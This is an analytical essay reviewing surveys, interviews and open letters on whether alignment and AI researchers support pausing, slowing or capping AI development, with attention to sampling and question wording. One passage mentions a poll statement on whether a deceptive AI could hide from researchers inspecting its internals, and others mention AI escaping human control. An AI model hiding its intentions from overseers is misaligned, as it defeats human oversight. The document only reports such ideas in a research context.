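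The explanation also fits the statement about forbidding alignment research better than the one about whether alignment and capabilities are compatible goals. If alignment research has a negligible effect on capabilities, there is little reason to forbid it, but the two goals could still be incompatible. A person could think both that alignment research does nothing for capabilities and that rapid progress in capabilities will make alignment impossible.

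The public data would allow a rough test of whether Berg and colleagues are right. In response to one statement, most respondents said they did not expect AGI within five years. Those who did expect it should have been especially likely to reject the strict rule, since they presumably think capabilities are advancing fastest. That pattern would be only weak support, because people who expect AGI soon might also accept more risk to finish alignment research in time. A better test would be to ask researchers how many days sooner they think the next generation of models will arrive because of their last project, and then whether they would still have done the project if that number were ten times larger.

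AE Studio had a stake in the result. Berg and colleagues write that the difference between respondents' own views and their predictions is particularly interesting for the company's own alignment research. *The case for a negative alignment tax* uses the survey to introduce an argument that safe AI may not carry the large alignment tax that researchers used to predict. This is a reason to keep the figures separate from the company's explanation of them, but it doesn't make the figures wrong, and the company published its data.

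### What respondents expected their colleagues to think

Respondents predicted that the community would see alignment and capabilities work as incompatible, but their own answers leaned fairly strongly against that view. They also misjudged their colleagues' views on several other subjects.

| Subject | Respondents' own views | What they predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research that might advance capabilities | About 70% disagreed that it should not be done | The community would be against it |
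| Alignment and capabilities as "mutually exclusive goals" | About 65% disagreed | The community would agree |
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | The community would expect it |
| Significant progress on alignment before AGI | Fairly hopeful, or at least not pessimistic | The community would be less hopeful |
| Making alignment more multidisciplinary | Over 55% agreed | The community would be lukewarm |

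Berg and colleagues looked for something like the false-consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their opinions. They found nearly the opposite for the capabilities statements, where most respondents held a view that they thought most of their colleagues didn't hold. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A standard example is a lecture that confuses everyone, but nobody asks a question because each student assumes the others have understood.

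Part of the difference could come from the way the survey asked for predictions. Suppose 60 out of 100 researchers agree with a statement, 40 disagree, and everyone knows this. All 100 might answer "somewhat agree" when asked what the community believes. Predicted agreement would then be 100% and actual agreement only 60%, although nobody had made a mistake. AE Studio suggests that a future survey could let people predict the whole spread of answers, which would avoid the problem.

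But this can only exaggerate a majority, not turn a majority that disagrees into a prediction that the community agrees. That reversal happened with both capabilities statements and, in a similar way, with AGI timelines. The result about multidisciplinary research is less impressive, because "neutral" is a reasonable summary of a community in which a little over half agree.

A more serious doubt is whether the respondents' own answers represent the community. The answers that Berg and colleagues call the "ground truth" come from 124 people who chose to take the survey. If researchers who didn't respond are more worried about advancing capabilities, the respondents' predictions might be right about the field and look wrong only when compared with this sample. But the respondents predicted the popularity of different kinds of alignment research very accurately, which suggests they know the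 field reasonably well. It would be at least a little surprising if they were so wrong about capabilities.

If the misprediction is real, prominent writers may have caused it. People who took capability externalities very seriously, such as MIRI's leaders, who kept their results private, made the best-known arguments about them. Researchers who disagreed had less reason to write about the subject. In optional written answers, some respondents complained that a few thought leaders had too much influence on the community. AE Studio had a language model summarise these answers, so it is hard to tell how common the complaint was.

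Researchers who overestimate their colleagues' disapproval may avoid useful projects or keep quiet about them. The finding also weakens insiders' impressions of what everyone thinks, a common kind of evidence about the field. *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, a later set of polls, reports that people the organisers had talked to had "very different intuitions about where the alignment community stands".

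### Who answered

Respondents were mostly under 30, and 84% were male. About 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more, and 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation. Respondents who named their employer came from two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research. Google DeepMind isn't among those named, though its staff may have taken part without naming it.

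One critic, commenting on AE Studio's joint write-up, had started the survey but given up. The critic called it long and sometimes poorly worded, with compulsory questions that seemed uninteresting. The critic also thought busy researchers would be reluctant to answer questions from a little-known for-profit company, or to answer them candidly, and therefore expected that respondents would tend to be junior, often without a full-time job in the field, and that the "leaders" among them would run small or informal groups.

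AE Studio replied that a respondent's expectations while filling in the survey are poor evidence about who else completed it. It pointed to the list of employers and to the fact that about 80% of the sample had some kind of funding for their work and about 75% had done the work for more than a year. It also argued that the survey was worth a researcher's time, since a $40 donation for 15 minutes is $160 an hour, roughly what someone on $330,000 a year earns.

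The figures on funding and experience show that most respondents weren't casual visitors. The list of employers is weaker evidence, because a single respondent was enough to put OpenAI on it. The donation gave busy people a reason to respond, but that doesn't prove they did. One early respondent took 30 minutes, including the optional questions, which halves the donation rate to $80 an hour.

AE Studio's own numbers also partly support the critic. If 40% of respondents had at least two years' experience, 60% had less. The 18% who were leaders make up about 22 of the 124 respondents, which is a lot for a sample this size. Large laboratories have many researchers for each leader, so many of these leaders probably did come from small groups.

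MATS is a training programme for alignment researchers. Its applicants for summer 2024, and the mentors who wanted to work with them, had similar research priorities to the survey's respondents, including a preference for studying existing models over theory. This suggests that the survey's sample wasn't unusual in its research priorities. It does little to answer the critic, since applicants to a training programme are mostly the junior people the critic had in mind, and the comparison didn't cover views on a pause.

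Kai Williams, who did complete the survey, cautioned that he had been strongly motivated by the $40 donation and wasn't sure he had done enough alignment research to count as an alignment researcher. He had heard about the survey in an online chat group for AI Safety Camp, a programme for people entering the field. The camp's funding was in doubt at the time, and it went on to receive 37 of the 93 donations, more than any other organisation.

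Berg answered that the camp had publicly appealed for money, which may explain why so many people chose it, and that only 7 of the 124 respondents said they were involved with it. That is a fair reply to the suggestion that its members dominated the survey, but some respondents who weren't involved may still have filled in the form mainly to help the camp.

### How much the sample affects the headline

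Williams also used AE Studio's online tool to divide the respondents by whether they had published a paper. About 55% of those who had published supported a pause or slowdown, compared with about 75% of those who had not. He asked which group people should rely on.

Support was 55% among published researchers and 75% among unpublished newcomers, so the overall figure depends on the mix of the two groups. If *p* is the share of the sample that had published, overall support is 0.55*p* + 0.75(1 − *p*), or 0.75 − 0.20*p*. Each extra 10 percentage points of published researchers lowers overall support by 2 points. Overall support of two-thirds implies that about 42% of the sample had published, and support of 60% implies that 75% had.

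Support is above half in both groups, so there is a majority whatever the mix. Berg said that the key results generally survive this kind of filtering, and he is right about whether most people agreed. The size of the majority is much less certain, and could be anywhere from just over half to three-quarters of alignment researchers.

The groups are also small. If 42% of the sample had published, that is 52 people, of whom about 29 (55%) were in support. Even if the sample were random, a group of 52 would have a margin of error of roughly 14 points, so support among published researchers could be anywhere from 41% to 69%. The 20-point difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 17 points. It probably isn't pure chance, but the true difference could be small, especially as Williams noticed it while looking through answers to many questions.

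Neither group is obviously the better one to rely on. Published researchers may know more about the technical problems, but counting only them excludes people who do unpublished work inside companies. It also favours those who have been in the field longest, who may have more to lose from a pause. The 55% is more relevant to a reader who wants to know what established academics think, while the 75% may be more relevant to a campaign looking for volunteers.

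Reweighting can't correct for people who never answered. Suppose, with invented figures, that there were 500 alignment researchers in 2024. Of the 125 who took the survey, 81, or 65%, support a pause or slowdown. If 40% of the other 375 also support one, the total is 231 out of 500, or 46%. Supporters would be a majority only if they made up at least 45% of the people who didn't respond. A commenter asked AE Studio how many alignment researchers there were and what share of them it had reached. Nobody can work out a response rate without knowing how many there were.

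### "Pausing or dramatically slowing"

An EA Forum commenter asked Berg whether the pause statement was double-barrelled, meaning that it joined two claims, so agreement wouldn't show which one a person meant. The statement does have this fault, because someone who wants every large training run to stop tomorrow can agree with it, and so can someone who opposes any stop but wants new models to come out half as often.

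The figure of over 60% combines respondents who want a pause with those who want only a slowdown, so it sets an upper limit on support for a pause among these respondents but no lower limit. For example, if 64 out of 100 respondents agreed, 55 could want a pause and 9 only a slowdown, or 10 could want a pause and 54 only a slowdown.

Berg accepted that the wording was unsuitable for distinguishing support for a full pause from support for a slowdown. But AE Studio wanted to know whether alignment researchers find the current rapid progress in capabilities acceptable, and he argued that the "or" makes no real difference to that question.

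This is a reasonable defence of the question, since anyone who wants either a pause or a dramatic slowdown is unhappy with the present pace. If anything, the question would understate dissatisfaction, because some people might think the present pace is unsafe but prefer mandatory safety tests to either option. But this defence does little to justify the write-up's heading for the result, "Alignment researchers support a pause". The sentence below the heading gives the full wording, but many readers will remember the heading.

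The statement also leaves out who would do the slowing, which part of development they would slow, for how long, and whether other countries would join in. Marta, the invented researcher who would welcome a halt that everyone observed but would vote against starting one today, could honestly choose almost any point on the scale. The word "currently" might push her towards disagreeing.

Another of Berg and colleagues' findings suggests that these details matter. They trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict respondents' opinions from their personalities and moral values. The best single predictor of their views on the pause statement was how much they valued liberty, which the survey defined partly as resistance to excessive government control. Berg concluded that liberty seems to mediate researchers' willingness to support a pause.

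That claim is too strong, because a variable can help predict an answer without causing it. But people who value liberty may well have imagined a government imposing the pause, while others imagined companies agreeing to one. Berg and colleagues recommend studying how researchers would react to a government-enforced pause, which can't be inferred from the answers to their own question.

### How later writers cited the result

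Summaries of the finding soon dropped the word "dramatically". Berg and colleagues' summary refers to support for "pausing or slowing AI development", and a later contributor to the EA Forum wrote that most alignment researchers supported pausing or slowing down AI progress. Both versions keep the "or", so neither implies that most researchers want a pause, but they make the slowdown sound milder than the one respondents were asked about.

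A volunteer for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, changed the meaning more. The volunteer, who disclosed this connection in a comment on LessWrong, wrote that most alignment researchers support pausing AI development to give alignment research time to catch up. This wording leaves out the slowdown and adds a reason for the pause.

Respondents generally didn't think that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI, and Berg and colleagues say that this view "naturally pairs" with support for a pause or slowdown. That is a sensible guess at the reason for the support, but they didn't ask respondents why they supported one. Some may have been worried about people misusing AI or companies gaining too much power. Others might, like MIRI's leaders, want the time for something other than alignment research.

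## Other surveys and interviews

AE Studio asked alignment researchers whether they supported a pause or dramatic slowdown in AI development, and over 60% did. Most other surveys and interviews of AI safety researchers have asked about different things, such as how likely a catastrophe is or which kinds of work deserve more money. The survey that asked most clearly about the pace of AI covered a much larger group, people who publish at the main AI conferences, and slightly more of them wanted faster progress than slower.

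### Interviews with 17 safety experts

Euan McLean interviewed 17 people in AI safety between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), including Ajeya Cotra, Richard Ngo, Neel Nanda and Nora Belrose. McLean looked for people with varied opinions and backgrounds who were easy to reach.

McLean asked what the first human-level AI would look like, whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, how the safety community might prevent one, what work would reduce the risk most, and what mistakes the community had made. None of these questions was about slowing AI or limiting its capabilities, but some interviewees raised the subject. Three favoured slowing development in some way, and one was explicitly against it. When discussing mistakes, three said it was bad to campaign for a pause, while one supported a pause.

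McLean points out that the others may have had views on this that never came up. Anywhere from 3 to 16 of the 17 could have favoured slowing down. McLean also approached some MIRI staff, but nobody from MIRI took part. They would probably have added to the support for a halt.

The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. Ben Cottier wanted to give researchers time to try more approaches because he wasn't optimistic about finding a good alignment strategy. Alex Turner would have preferred AI to advance more slowly naturally, but he opposed the proposals for a pause, which he saw as a panicked response to baseless fears. A survey could have counted Turner as either a supporter or an opponent of restraint, depending on whether it asked only about slower progress or only about a pause.

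Eight interviewees stressed technical solutions when discussing what the safety community should do, and five of them had safety tests for frontier models in mind. Seven stressed regulation, while two said they weren't enthusiastic about it. The most common proposal was a rule that new models must pass safety tests before release. Holly Elmore also wanted governments to have emergency powers to shut down data centres running a dangerous model. These measures would help to build the brakes, in Carlsmith's phrase, so interest in restraint probably went beyond the three people who called for a slowdown. But a required test delays only the models that fail it, and someone can support testing because they expect most models to pass.

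McLean also asked many interviewees whether the research they favoured could speed up AI capabilities. They often objected that nearly any useful safety research might do that. Cotra thought that work adding only raw power is harmful, but that work greatly improving people's understanding or control of AI is worth doing even if it speeds up capabilities. She compared AI developers to drivers in fog, with piles of gold along the way, spikes all around and a cliff at the end. In her view, if they are heading for the cliff anyway, clearing the fog is better, even though they will then drive faster.

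The comparison assumes that drivers who see the cliff will turn away, which is less certain if each is afraid of losing the gold to someone else. Still, the interviewees' reaction resembles that of AE Studio's respondents, about 70% of whom rejected a rule against research that might advance capabilities. But five of the interviewees thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed at all, which McLean links to the worry that the three companies are bringing AGI closer and fuelling a race.

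### Polls that left out slowing

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed people who were going to attend, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. Forty-three of the 59 wanted the field to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power. Respondents also chose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more money or staff. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy, while only 15% chose technical AI safety research.

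The published results include no item on slowing or limiting AI, so these answers are not clear evidence of a turn from alignment towards restraint. One respondent wrote that a slowdown, pause or moratorium should have been a separate category, and would have given it much more. "Advocacy" could mean campaigning for a moratorium or for protection against pandemics. The questions were also about extra resources, so someone who thinks technical research is essential but already well funded had a good reason not to choose it.

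One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, had them read memos by prominent members of the same group, and then presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser agreed that the guest list leaned towards people worried about existential risk, but thought many invitees had probably completed the survey before they read the memos or saw the full agenda.

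The order matters most for the result about people seizing power, since several popular memos made that case. The guest list is a bigger problem for anyone interested in restraint. Another commenter listed five groups whose strongest critics of the consensus should attend, including MIRI and PauseAI, which both want a halt. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented.

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), an organisation that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, ran another set of polls in 2026. Fourteen researchers first rated 14 statements in private, on an 11-point scale from −5 ("strongly disagree") to +5 ("strongly agree"). Readers of the EA Forum then rated the same statements and one more, casting 1,444 votes, about 96 per statement.

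None of the 15 statements concerned slowing AI or limiting its capabilities. They covered subjects such as animal welfare, AI consciousness, and whether a deceptive AI could hide from researchers who inspect its internal workings. An earlier set of polls in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) came a little closer with the statement "Alignment to specific values is underrated in research relative to control". Tidmarsh explained in a comment that "specific values" meant any goal other than deferring to humans. A person could therefore agree or disagree without having any opinion on how capable AI should be, although "control" may remind readers of Bostrom's capability control.

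CaML's panel did not vote on a pause, and it would be a poor guide to alignment researchers' views even if it had. Howie Lempel commented that about five of the 14 members seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and at least two more focused particularly on suffering. CaML accepted the criticism. The EA Forum version of its report describes most of the panel as focused on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale), but CaML left this out when it introduced the panel on LessWrong.

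Vasco Grilo, an EA Forum user, wanted to take part but didn't know how to answer. He wrote that his answers could range from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on how CaML defined its terms. For example, one statement was that benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, will become useless, and Grilo wanted to know how many benchmarks, by what date and how useless. He suggested making each statement precise enough for Metaculus, a forecasting website where someone eventually has to rule on what happened. CaML replied that more precision might make the polls harder to take.

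Other comments suggest that Grilo had a point. One respondent took the statement that the "backfire risks of AI values alignment outweigh the expected positives" to be about whether an aligned AI would turn out better than an unaligned one. CaML had meant to compare giving an AI particular values with making it easy for people to correct. Two people with the same opinions could therefore have voted on opposite sides, and the average vote would not show the misunderstanding. A poll on whether to "limit AI capabilities" would have the same problem, because the phrase could mean at least five things.

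### Field's survey of AI experts

A survey of a broader group did include an item on how soon people should build very capable AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Most of the people he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He found most of the safety researchers through a fellowship in Cambridge, where he did the study.

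Field asked, "Which best describes your position on when we should build AGI?" He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents could say that people should never build it, that they should build it "eventually, but not soon" or "soon, but not as fast as possible", or that developers should make AI more powerful and general as quickly as they can.

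Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". People who worked in industry were more divided, and Field found little consensus within or between the groups.

Field reports that only 9.3% of respondents were safety researchers, while 66.3% were academics, 16.3% worked in industry and 8.1% did something else. These shares match 8, 57, 14 and 7 people out of 86, so 25 of the 111 respondents apparently didn't give their job. If five of the eight safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", the true share among similar researchers could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%.

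The meaning of an answer also depends on when the respondent expects AGI. An academic who doesn't expect it before 2070 can choose "eventually, but not soon" and be happy with today's pace, while a safety researcher who expects it in 2028 and chooses the same option wants a large slowdown. Only "never" clearly implies a limit on what people may build. This ambiguity is a problem with Field's sample, because 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

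Another of Field's statements was "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time", and only 17% agreed. This doesn't show that the other 83% want AI to advance quickly, since some of them may have been neutral. The statement also combines two claims, and someone who wants AI to slow down might agree that safety work slows progress but consider it a good use of time for that reason.

Field also had each participant read one of four short passages, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention catastrophic risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. This is weak evidence that the memos didn't sway the summit's attendees, although a memo by a respected colleague may be more persuasive than an extract in a survey.

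### What AI researchers at large prefer

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at six of the main AI research venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people responded, 15% of those reached. AI Impacts described the subject vaguely in the invitations and offered $50 for taking part, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions about AI risk.

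They asked which "rate of global AI progress" over the following five years would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". They added an instruction: "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally." The answers were:

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
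| Much slower | 4.8% |

In total, 34.7% wanted slower progress and 38.4% wanted faster progress. Because the people who chose the current speed can be counted with either group, a supporter of restraint could correctly report that 62% of AI researchers don't want AI to speed up, and an opponent could correctly report that 65% don't want it to slow down.

The instruction about all projects makes this question a good measure of what people find desirable. Respondents didn't have to worry that careful companies would fall behind reckless ones, or that China would ignore an American rule. A person who thinks a slowdown would be good but impossible could still choose "somewhat slower". However, the answers don't measure how many people would support a real policy, which might affect some projects much more than others.

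"Current speed" also meant the speed in 2023. If progress has accelerated since then, a respondent who was happy with that speed might now want AI to slow down without having changed their mind.

The survey question offered equal numbers of slower and faster options, which eases the concern that it favored the view of Katja Grace, who had argued a year earlier that slowing AI deserved serious thought. The result also gave her view little support. Nonresponse is a more serious concern, since 85% of the people contacted didn't take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the study, reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes a badly skewed sample less likely, though within each group the people who responded might still differ from those who didn't.

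Support for safety research was much broader than support for slowing down. About 70% of respondents thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did. Grace and colleagues defined this research as work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities. Even if everyone who wanted slower progress was among the 70%, about 35% of respondents must have wanted more safety research without wanting AI to slow down. This is probably the best available evidence that many AI researchers see the two as separate questions.

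After reading a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI may deliver exactly what people ask for and not what they want, 54% of respondents called this alignment problem very important or one of the most important in the field. A majority also thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than those other problems.

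*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of a newer edition of the AI Impacts survey, from 2024. It describes the series as collecting forecasts of when AI will match humans, how quickly it will advance and whether the results will be good or bad. These forecasts don't update the 2023 preferences in the table above, because researchers can expect fast progress without wanting it.

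The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 researchers, mostly academics, for a report that a panel of its members published in 2025. About 70% opposed a stronger proposal, which was to halt research aimed at AGI until full safety and control mechanisms exist. But 77% said they would rather design AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than pursue AGI directly. Most of these researchers apparently didn't think AGI should be the field's goal, but also didn't want to stop others from working towards it.

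### How the wording changes the answer

Only four of these surveys asked people something about how fast AI should advance or whether work on it should stop.

| Survey | Population and sample | Recruitment | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AE Studio, 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers | Posts on online forums; response rate unknown | "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development" | Over 60% agreed |
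| Field, 2025 | 111 AI experts, few of them safety researchers | Mostly email; about 10% responded | "Which best describes your position on when we should build AGI?" | Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon"; little consensus overall |
| Grace and colleagues, surveyed in 2023 | 2,778 authors of AI papers, with many questions going to only some of them | Email and $50; 15% responded | The "rate of global AI progress" that would make people "most optimistic" | 34.7% slower, 26.9% current speed, 38.4% faster |
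| AAAI panel, 2025 | 475 people, mostly academics | Voluntary survey of AI researchers | Whether to halt research aimed at AGI until full safety and control mechanisms exist | About 70% opposed |

How much more alignment researchers favor restraint than other AI researchers depends on which survey answers count as equivalent. The gap between 60% of alignment researchers and 34.7% of AI Impacts' respondents is about 25 percentage points. But "dramatically slowing" sounds more like "much slower", which only 4.8% of AI Impacts' respondents chose, and using that figure makes the gap about 55 points.

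The right comparison depends on how long the pause is. If every AI project stopped for six months and then continued at its old speed, the world would lose a tenth of five years' progress, so a supporter of that pause might reasonably choose "somewhat slower". A supporter of a five-year halt would have had to choose "much slower", since there was no option for stopping.

A halt until AI is controllable is an even stricter proposal. It could last a year or forever, depending on how hard control turns out to be, and someone who thinks full control is impossible would read it as a permanent ban. The AAAI question was also about research, while many pause proposals would stop only the largest training runs. A researcher could therefore want AI to advance at half its present speed and still be among the 70% who opposed a halt.

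No item in the table concerns a cap on capability or compute. Support for a cap can't be inferred from the other answers, because it depends so much on where the cap would be set. A person content with the current speed might accept Aguirre's cap on training as a precaution but reject the much lower one in MIRI's draft treaty. A person who wants an immediate halt might find Aguirre's cap far too high.

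Marta, the invented alignment researcher, would give a different impression in each survey. She could tell AI Impacts that she wants much slower progress, because she is asked to assume that the slowdown would affect everyone. She might choose "eventually, but not soon" in Field's survey. She would probably tell the AAAI panel that she opposes a halt, since she doesn't think governments could enforce it yet. She would want to know how high a cap would be set and who would inspect the data centres.

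AI researchers' answers can change a great deal with the wording of a question. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. These are almost the same event, so the gap of nearly 70 years is hard to explain except by the wording. Opinions about restraint may be more stable than forecasts, but nobody has tested this by giving similar groups of researchers different versions of a question about slowing AI.

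AE Studio and AI Impacts asked different groups differently worded questions. Measuring how much each difference affected the results would require asking both groups the same question. Of these surveys, only Field's asked safety researchers and other AI researchers the same question about timing, and it included about eight safety researchers.

### Risk estimates and restraint

High estimates of extinction risk do not by themselves show support for slowing AI, though people sometimes cite them that way. Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Across three versions of the question, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave an answer of at least 10%.

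If everyone who put the risk at 10% or more wanted AI to slow down, at least 41% of respondents should have chosen one of the slower options, but only 34.7% did. AI Impacts distributed the questions at random, so the people who answered one should be similar to those who answered another. On the version of the risk question with the highest estimates, at least 16.7% of respondents (51.4% − 34.7%) must therefore have put the risk at 10% or more without preferring slower progress. On the version with the lowest estimates, it was at least 6.5%. The real shares are larger if some of the people who wanted slower progress put the risk below 10%.

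The estimates are also unreliable. One version of the question was about extinction or disempowerment from any future advance in AI, and another was only about cases where humans fail to control advanced AI. The second kind of disaster is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Yet the median answer was 5% for the broader question and 10% for the narrower one, though no respondent saw both. Mentioning a specific way for things to go wrong may have made disaster easier to imagine.

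Even people who have carefully considered the risk of extinction and arrived at the same estimate can disagree about what to do. Suppose two researchers both put the risk at 20%. One thinks two more years of safety research would reduce it to 12%, and supports a slowdown. The other opposes a pause because they agree with Belrose that it would end in a dangerous jump in capability, and think it would raise the risk to 22%.

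The expected benefits matter too. In AI Impacts' survey, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group still saw at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction. Someone who accepts Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery might put the risk much higher and still want to go ahead fairly soon, to save people who would otherwise die of old age.

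A person who thinks extinction very unlikely could still want slower progress, to allow more time to prepare for other harms. In the same survey, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening economic inequality.

Researchers who are worried about AI risk are more likely to favour delaying AGI, but many of them don't. In Field's survey, people's views on when to build AGI were strongly correlated with how seriously they took the risks. Respondents rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, with the statement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

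A survey could measure the connection better by asking for two estimates of the risk, one if AI continues at its present speed and one if every project moves at half that speed. The difference would show whether a respondent thinks slowing down would help. The survey could also ask how large the difference would have to be for them to accept the delay.

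## Open letters and what their signatures show

The organisers of an open letter choose its wording, and people can only sign it or not, whereas survey respondents can disagree with a statement. But most signatures are public and may lose the signatory some goodwill at work, so they can be better evidence of conviction than survey answers, which are usually private. Four open letters and statements about advanced AI have drawn wide attention since 2023, and their signatories asked for quite different things.

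### What each text requests

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) appeared eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" any training of "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". Under the proposal, the pause would be "public and verifiable", and governments would impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree to one quickly. Researchers would concentrate on making AI more accurate, safe and aligned, among other things. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers explained that other AI research could continue and that products already on the market could stay there, but warned that their answers might not reflect the signatories' views.

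In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers "such as pandemics and nuclear war" (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The organisers wrote in a preamble that they hoped to "open up discussion" and that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023).

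That sentence names a risk but doesn't propose a policy, so people could sign it whether they wanted to stop every large training run or wanted more money for alignment research while development continued at full speed.

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. This is close to a capability cap, since it would forbid only systems above a certain level of ability. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories, but they included faith leaders, policymakers and artists as well as scientists, so the total is weak evidence of what researchers think. *New Statement Calls For Not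 Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that 64% of people in the organisers' polling agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo, but this is also weak evidence of researchers' views.

Signatories can accept the two conditions and still disagree about how long the prohibition would last. One may expect a scientific consensus within five years, while another may think it will never come, which would make the prohibition permanent. Some also signed for reasons that had little to do with alignment. In *The perpetual technological cage*, one signatory argues that without a global consensus everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits.

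The most recent of the four, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July 2026. It was open only to employees of AI companies, and 1,134 had signed by launch day. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". (Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems.)

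| Text | Who would act | What they would do | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI laboratories, or governments if the laboratories refused | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 | After six months or more |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nobody in particular | Give the risk of extinction a high priority | No end stated |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Nobody in particular | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
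| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government, with other countries | Develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development | Doesn't apply, since nothing would slow down yet |

Only the pause letter called for anyone to stop work already under way. It quoted an earlier OpenAI statement that "at some point" the most advanced projects should perhaps agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power, and responded, "We agree. That point is now." In July 2026 OpenAI endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" as a company, and wrote that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. OpenAI could use nearly the same words three years later because the new letter set no date.

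### Why people signed the pause letter

In *Why They're Worried*, written for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the pause letter's first signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred with public addresses, along with nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. Of the 143 people they contacted, 37 (26%) contributed, 21 in conversation and the rest in writing. The interviewees included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads on five continents. The paper was not peer reviewed, but the interviewees read and approved the way it presented them.

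Almost none of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, didn't believe any signatory expected one. The group was divided on whether they wanted a pause. Many identified with the call for one, and one struggled to think of a time in history when a six-month cooling-off period wouldn't have improved the adoption of a technology. More than a few thought six months was unrealistic or the wrong step. Struckman and Kupiec describe these groups with words such as "many" and "few", so their interviews don't give a percentage who wanted the literal pause.

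Some signatories disagreed with most of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. An anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter, and Perilli didn't want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work. By contrast, the programmer James Koppel didn't think anyone could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4, and argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was too high.

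They signed anyway because they expected the letter to have other effects:

- All of them thought AI was moving too fast, and many valued a public statement of that worry more than the specific proposal.
- Some wanted to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, said the letter gave them "some cover".
- Many hoped to get regulators moving. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would.
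- Nearly everyone wanted the public to understand AI better. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in new situations, would have been happy with the extra attention even if the moratorium failed.

Their worries varied as much as their aims. Most didn't expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter describe, and they talked more about false information, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few large companies. Several worried that developers can't explain or direct what their models do, which is close to the alignment problem. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, pointed out that a system may satisfy the goal its designers wrote down in a way they never wanted.

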